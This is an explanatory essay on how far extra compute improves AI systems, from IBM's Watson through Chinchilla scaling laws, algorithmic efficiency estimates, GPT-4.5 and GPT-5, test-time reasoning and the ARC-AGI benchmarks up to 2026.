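In 2011 observers disagreed about what Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory meant. Kurzweil thought the ability to combine ideas into nested structures, as language does, sets people apart, and he called Watson "a stunning example" of computers' growing ability to do the same. Goertzel, who quotes him, thought this went too far. He thought Watson matched the text of a question against a large body of possible answer text, and that an architecture like Watson's barely touched other parts of human intelligence, such as imagination, abstraction without words and the learning of practical skills.

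The New Atlantis (2011) was harsher, calling Watson "essentially search engine technology" with some basic language processing added. It argued that most clues contain keywords that lead straight to the answer, and gave examples of Watson's errors on clues that did not. In the category "U.S. Cities", one clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. When another clue asked for a period of art, Watson answered "Picasso".

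A reader of *The New Atlantis* replied that finding a page that contains the answer is much easier than producing the answer. IBM's ablation supports this. Without its evidence scorers, Watson got only half of the clues right, even with its search and question analysis intact. The same reader passed on IBM's explanation of the Toronto mistake, that category names are an unreliable guide to the type of answer, so Watson did not rely on them. The critic's claim that Watson mostly applied existing methods was better supported. Ferrucci and colleagues said much the same, since they thought the way the system combined its algorithms mattered more than any single one.

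Today's language models can answer questions like these without Watson's pipeline. Developers train one large network on text and don't have to write separate programs to check dates or types of answer. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson well. Watson's hand-engineered components improved it steadily until progress slowed, and then a method that relied on learning and much more training compute replaced them. The newer models also support Kurzweil's general expectation that computers would learn to handle complicated language, but Watson was weak evidence for that because the later progress came from a different design.

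Goertzel predicted that within ten years Watson's "descendants" would play *Jeopardy!* without stupid mistakes. Language models are not really Watson's descendants, and they still make mistakes, though usually different ones. He also expected the technologies behind Watson to contribute to human-level AI. That may still happen in a limited way, because many current systems search for documents before they answer. The critics were right that Watson was nowhere near general intelligence, but *The New Atlantis* also guessed that joking would be about the last thing AI achieved. Language models can now explain most of the puns that Watson got wrong, and they can write tolerable ones.

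Watson could usefully estimate its own confidence, a strength that language models have struggled to match. For a clue whose answer was Voldemort, its best candidate was Harry Potter, with 37 per cent confidence, so it did not press the buzzer. A language model would probably get that clue right, but on a more obscure question it may invent an answer and state it as confidently as a true one.

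## Language models: what more training compute has bought

Thousands of extra processor cores made Watson faster but did not improve its answers, because the program stayed the same. Training a language model with more compute, however, produces a different program, and usually a better one. This makes language models the strongest evidence for the method version of the claim.

A language model is a neural network that receives some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". During training, the network makes predictions like this throughout an enormous collection of text, and the training program keeps adjusting the numbers inside the network, called parameters, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody writes a rule about capitals,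 but the network has to store something about them to predict such sentences well, just as it has to store something about arithmetic to predict worked sums well.

The training code can stay almost the same while the model grows a thousandfold. In a sense, running an existing program on a bigger machine does produce a more capable system, and this is about as close as the evidence comes to supporting the strict version of the claim. But the developers also have to enlarge the network and find more text.

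### The scaling law

Researchers measure a model's predictions by its loss. For one token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and certainty gives zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to their average loss:

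$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

- L is the average loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Text is never fully predictable: "My sister's name is" can continue in thousands of ways.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
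- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training text.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponents α and β determine how fast each term shrinks.

A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that developers can lower. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the size of the model (N) has to halve the amount of training text (D).

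In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most new compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Dividing the compute this way raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, by more than 7 points, to 67.5 per cent.

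Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on far more text, because a small model costs less to run.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published formula fitted these points badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the original paper's other two methods gave about 20. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants added to the error. The corrected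 formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the original paper's practical advice still holds.

### What ten times the compute buys

With the corrected constants, E is 1.817, and the formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.157. The table shows how that loss changes with more compute. An even split means the model and the text grow by the same factor.

| | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Reducible loss |
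|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| 10 times the compute, split evenly | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 times, split evenly | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 times, all spent on size | 0.007 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss (about 30 per cent with the original constants) and leaves E unchanged. The next tenfold increase removes a third of what is left, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the loss by less. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of text, and its constants also imply a reduction of about a third.

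With ten times the compute, the total loss falls only from 1.974 to 1.921, and the model's typical (geometric average) probability for the correct token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. A change this small in average loss can still include a large change in what the model can do.

The formula is also less reliable outside the range of the experiments behind it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data, then used it to predict the larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened. A forecast for a model with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute may therefore be inaccurate.

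### Why compute stalls without data

Developers can't rely on compute alone, as the last row of the table shows. If they spend it all on a larger network and keep the text fixed, the 0.075 of loss from limited text remains, so even infinite compute would remove only about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss. The evenly split model with 1,000 times the compute does much better, but it needs about 44 trillion tokens of text.

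Processors can get cheaper every year even if people write no more text for models to train on. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the returns diminish. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han observed that training dozens of times on a carefully filtered collection works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. They also pointed out that filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much. Developers now add synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Patel and Han did not test how far it can replace new human text, but said they had no particular reason to think it would fail.

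Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. Either way, a forecast based only on the price of chips leaves out data, which is an equally important input in the scaling law.

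### From predicting text to doing tasks

People want a language model to do things like add numbers correctly or fix a program, and its average loss is a poor guide to any one such ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a long sum, and that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The model has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00045, less than a hundredth of the reduction that Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute.

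In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Typically, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can tell from smaller models' failures whether a larger one will fail too.

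Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these leaps were a mirage produced by the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole answer is right 11 per cent of the time. That rises to 35 per cent when the chance per token is 90 per cent, and to 90 per cent when it is 99 per cent. The score for complete answers therefore rises sharply even though the model improves gradually at each token.

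This explains some of the leaps, but they still matter. A customer who needs a correct sum has no use for one with eight correct digits out of ten. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a similar objection, that even on a smooth scale it matters when a model rises above a useful baseline. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained* (2024) also cites work in which many tasks still showed leaps when researchers used gradual measures.

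Luck in training is another explanation for sudden leaps in ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained many models of each size on addition, starting each model from different random values, and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see a sudden leap only because the smaller model landed in the bad group and the larger one in the good group.

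Zhengxiao Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a high loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, whatever their size. This would make the scaling law more useful for forecasting if the link between loss and ability were steady, but often it is not. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results and found that performance on a task closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

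The disagreement is therefore narrower than it was in 2022. Some of the sudden leaps are due to how tasks are scored, and others are due to chance. Average scores over many tasks are fairly predictable, but forecasters still cannot reliably predict how much compute a particular new ability will need. The method version requires every ability that matters to arrive eventually, and a falling average loss cannot show that this will happen.

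### How much came from better methods

Developers have also learned to get more from each unit of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. By this estimate, models became about 22,000 times more efficient over the whole period. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement in models than algorithmic progress did.

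A December 2025 study by Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of loss. It looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes in the same way, so differences in their scores show the effect of compute alone. The researchers attributed any further progress among the leading models to better methods. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, but the three generations gave such different results that the range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50.

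Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made training more efficient. They trained small models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

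Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains when they compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Because the advantage grew with scale, they extended the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated a total gain from better algorithms of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, both of which matter more at large scale. For small training runs, the total gain from better algorithms could be only about 20 times in a decade, less than the gain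 from hardware.

As with chess programs, these results make it impossible to divide the credit neatly between algorithms and compute. People invented the transformer, but most of its benefit appeared only because developers paid for very large training runs. A developer who stopped buying compute would also have missed most of the algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation, that researchers may have concentrated on methods that work at large scale because they expected to have the compute. If so, researchers with less compute might have found more methods that work well on small machines.

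However, the evidence for the largest gains is weak. Gundlach and colleagues' biggest model had 29 million parameters, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the measured trend into a large one.

Other researchers give most of the credit to data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and an experiment by Patel and Han supports it. Patel and Han combined publicly available training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year, and tested the resulting small models on fairly easy questions. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. But they warn that small models may benefit most from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. They also think better methods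 mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping the calculations stable, and a small experiment cannot measure that benefit.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extended to large models | 2.1 times |
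| Patel and Han | Easy questions, small models | 1.6 times |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of yearly gains in compute efficiency, with margins of error running from 1.1 to 300 times. Its author, who worked on some of them, guesses 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have few models to compare and their calculations can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would improve by 5^12, or about 244 million, times in a year.

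Even estimates that agree may not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all put the halving time at six to eight months, but argues that two of them concern training and the third concerns running a finished model. We can say with any confidence only that the compute needed to match an older leading model has been falling severalfold each year, which is enough to make hardware alone a poor measure of progress.

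### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's two main releases of 2025 suggest that more training compute does not always produce a better model. GPT-4.5, released in February, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, OpenAI had to train it across several computing clusters because no single one was big enough, and charged 15 times as much for input as it did for the smaller GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in August, was more capable than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI judged in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it very likely used less training compute, although the exact amounts are uncertain.

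GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, but it was not a failure of scaling. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to estimate what ten times GPT-4's compute should achieve, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least that well. On the capability scale in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, ten times the compute with unchanged methods adds about 0.39 points. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gain of 0.49. That is roughly the gain expected from the extra compute alone, with little sign of two years of better methods.

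GPT-5 scored 2.65. By the same calculation, a model built with GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to reach that score, or from 16 to about 100 times, depending on which Llama generation is used to set the rate. OpenAI reached it with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5 by changing how it trained the model.

The change was mainly in the training done after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the results, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running the model's code. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. From 2024, developers used this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

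Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a company that spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. The factor of ten is rough and varies by benchmark. OpenAI could presumably have done even better by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for experiments on such a large model.

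Reinforcement learning still requires pretraining. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem will almost always produce a success to learn from in 64 attempts, but a model with a one in 100,000 chance almost never will. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward on their own. The same training would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, so the later gains depend on earlier spending on compute.

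The comparison also covers only the final training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Its *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that, judging from media reports, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI, like IBM's team with Watson, used much of its computing power to find out what works, which is evidence for the inducement version of the claim.

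GPT-5 therefore refutes the idea that training compute determines a model's capability. It is weaker evidence against the method version, because reinforcement learning is also a general learning method that improves with compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that when GPT-5 came out, its smaller training run seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. Epoch AI, however, expected OpenAI's next generation to use more training compute again. The training done after pretraining had started at about a hundredth of pretraining's compute, and by one estimate it could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pretraining within eight months, and further growth would then require much more total compute.

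### How far this kind of model can go

The best argument for continuing is that progress has persisted through several changes in its source. Larger networks drove it at first, then more and better text, and then reinforcement learning. Patel and Han, writing in September 2026, attribute many of the gains of the previous two years to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. People who predicted a halt when one source of improvement weakened have so far been wrong. But this record is only a few years long, and it depends on researchers finding a new source each time.

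Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that any amount of compute will take language models to human-level intelligence. He believes they learn too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much data as a large model gets from text that would take a person many thousands of years to read. He also argues that a model that produces one token at a time will tend to drift into error. If each token has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such an error, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

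Both arguments have weaknesses. People who are blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so a large amount of visual data cannot be essential. Errors in a long answer are not independent, because a model can correct an earlier mistake, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so. LeCun also said in a 2022 interview that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes this down, but language models soon answered such questions correctly.

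LeCun can reply that describing a moving table is much easier than predicting, from a camera image, exactly where the cup will end up. He wants machines to learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, predicting its important features instead of every detail, and then to use that model to plan. This is a serious proposal, and robots still handle unfamiliar objects much less well than children do. But his claim about language models is hard to test because the models keep changing. Many now learn from images and sound as well as text, and from the results of their own actions. If a future version learns to predict the physical world well, LeCun could say it is no longer the kind of model he criticised.

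Even if LeCun is right, the method version could still be true. His alternative is also a neural network that learns from large amounts of data, and it would need plenty of compute. He and Sutton both doubt that language models are the way forward. They disagree with the companies that build them about what a machine should learn from, but still expect general intelligence to come from learning.

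## Letting a model compute longer before it answers

Researchers can test whether more processing improves an existing program's answers by letting a trained model work ten or a thousand times as long on each question. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls this test-time scaling and defines it as extra computation at the time of answering, with the model's parameters frozen. Training a larger model can't provide this test because it produces a new program.

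### Ways to use the extra compute

A language model does about two floating-point operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations per token. If it has to answer at once, it does no more work on a difficult sum than on a simple one of the same length. It can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, and the model can read each step when it writes the next one.

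A model can also answer the same question many separate times. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the answers can differ. A simple program can then return the most common one.

If there is a way to check answers, the program can keep generating them until one passes. The check may be a proof checker such as Lean, a set of tests for a piece of code, or another neural network that scores answers, although a network can be wrong. If the checker can also evaluate unfinished work, the program can search as chess programs do, abandoning poor lines of reasoning early and extending promising ones.

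Reasoning models automatically adjust how long they reason to the difficulty of the question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls this internal scaling. Users can often set the level of effort too, and they can combine long reasoning with sampling many answers.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

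$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Chance per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small, it takes about 1/p attempts to get a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If p is zero, extra attempts achieve nothing. As with machine-written proofs, extra attempts are also of little use without a way to recognise the right answer.

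*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this method improves results. In one experiment, models tried to repair faults in real software, and the software's own tests checked each repair. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt. Five attempts from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed more faults than one attempt from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

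On several tests, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of solved problems. A set of problems that vary widely in difficulty would produce this pattern. If as many problems have a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of being solved on each attempt as have a 1 to 10 per cent chance, each tenfold increase puts roughly the same number of new problems within reach.

However, none of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any problem from a set of programming competitions in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so p was probably not exactly zero, but a chance of one in a billion would be no more useful in practice than zero.

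On mathematics problems, the benefit of extra attempts depended heavily on recognising a right answer. The smaller Llama 3 model produced at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of the problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4 per cent in 10,000. But when a vote or a scoring network chose the answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. The first two figures also overstate the model's ability, because many of the answers are short numbers that it could produce by luck. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters found the right answer to 57 per cent of such problems in 10,000 attempts, compared with 0.27 per cent in one attempt.

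Voting stops helping because it can only find the answer that a model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and its most common wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If the percentages are reversed, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong.

### Where longer reasoning levels off or does harm

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute used per answer. Each tenfold increase in compute brought a roughly equal gain, as earlier researchers had found in chess. Accuracy can't rise above 100 per cent, so the gains must eventually shrink, and later experiments found that they often shrink well before accuracy reaches that limit.

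*s1* (2025) describes a model that researchers could make reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. It scored 57 per cent on a mathematics competition after about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. The gains from this and similar methods eventually flattened out, or stopped because the reasoning exceeded the amount of text the model could handle. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) points out that no general scaling law exists for inference, partly because the gain depends on the difficulty of the problem and the accuracy of the feedback.

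Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, a model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to calculate how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer. When the distraction was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. On the questions that contained code, however, OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning.

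Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was by far the best predictor, and Claude Opus 4 relied on it at first. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were poor predictors in these data. Showing the model examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues asked models to reason for longer. They also collected five answers to each question and compared the longest with the shortest, which showed some of the largest declines in accuracy. With five distractions in the fruit question, the accuracy of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. But this comparison is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more while trying to resolve a contradiction.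 On logic puzzles, longer answers were usually worse in this comparison, but the results were mixed when the researchers set the length.

These tasks were unusual, and the same models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the experiments don't show that long reasoning is generally harmful. But the same extra time helped one model and hurt another, which shows that the benefit depends on what a model does with the extra steps.

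### The ARC puzzles before reasoning models

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, provide the longest record of how different uses of compute affect performance on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule, such as "every object falls to the bottom", turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 by 30 cells. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles should not help.

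In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles. It used brute force, trying combinations of operations that people had written in advance until one fitted the examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that 49 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one team. The successful entries mostly used variations of brute force. Chollet and colleagues consider this a weakness of the test, because it rewarded computing power as well as abstract reasoning.

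Language models did much worse than brute force. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, although developers had scaled up such models more than 10,000-fold in between. The extra training compute improved the models' predictions of text but added very little skill at these puzzles.

Extra inference compute did help GPT-4o when its attempts could be checked. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had it write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, then chose among them by testing which ones reproduced the puzzle's examples. He solved about half of a sample of the public puzzles. Repeated sampling works best on problems like these, where running each program on the examples immediately eliminates most of the bad ones.

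Later that year, competitors raised the best score on the hidden puzzles from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). One of the most successful methods was test-time training, which uses compute during the test to change the model itself, adjusting its parameters for each puzzle before it answers.

### OpenAI's o3 and what it cost

In December 2024 OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, try an early version of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7 per cent of 100 private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much compute. Each sample used around 56,000 tokens, the length of a short book.

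ARC Prize's revised estimates put the cost at $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, while Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000. People had solved such puzzles for about $5 each.

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute added only about 5 percentage points. The smaller o3 run scored about 70 points higher than GPT-4o. Part of that gap also came from inference compute, since o3 wrote as much text as a short book on each puzzle and GPT-4o did not. But ARC Prize wrote that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Greenblatt had given GPT-4o thousands of attempts and a good checker, and still solved only about half of his public puzzles, whereas o3 solved 82.8 per cent of the public set with six samples.

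OpenAI had trained o3 to reason, and had also trained this version on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize did not test a version that had not trained on them, so nobody knows how much of the score came from that practice. OpenAI released a different version in April 2025, which scored 53 per cent at its medium setting.

### From 3 to more than 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle and is harder to solve by brute force. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. In May 2025 the best models, including the released o3, scored 3 per cent, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as no better than noise, although the same kind of reasoning had solved half of the older puzzles.

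Scores then rose quickly. According to ARC Prize, by December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54 per cent at $30. The Gemini system repeatedly proposed, checked and revised its solutions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that such loops were common among the best systems in the 2025 competition. In 2026, models passed 90 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 91.3 per cent in October and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November.

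Some of this improvement may have come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that developers trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like tasks, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 matched the numbers in a grid to the right ARC colours, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or colours. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After enough of this practice, a model has less to work out during the test.

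### ARC-AGI-3 and the importance of a model's memory

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has a few possible actions and must discover the goal without instructions. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores the square of 10/100, or 1 per cent.

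In ARC-AGI-3, reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so a model loses no points by thinking for longer. Even so, the best model when the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting, scored 0.5 per cent. In May GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or mistook the game for another one. Sometimes they completed a level without learning how the game worked.

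Another, simpler cause of the low scores was the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

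OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it wrote a sixth as many tokens. It did better with less computing because it no longer had to repeat its work.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on private games under two setups. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own memory features. The table shows the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

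| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the standard harness, more reasoning raised scores a great deal from low effort upwards, but the gains shrank from 21 points to about 3 as effort increased. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical. With the adapter, the level of effort hardly affected the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning scored 34 points higher than Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

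Low reasoning effort also did worse than no reasoning on the standard harness. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

People disagree about which score to quote. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the adapter is proprietary software and rival developers cannot use it. Chollet, replying to OpenAI's experiment in July, had distinguished between software made for the test and general settings available to every customer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered the general settings fair.

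The distinction matters because software made for particular games can produce high scores that don't transfer to others. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent in one game but left it at zero in another. OpenAI's memory features were not designed for these games, and human players also remember their earlier thinking. The adapter score is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do, while the standard score is better for comparing it with other models. The often-quoted rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent to Astra's 99.9 compares different harnesses, and on the standard one Astra scored 62.7.

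Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals.

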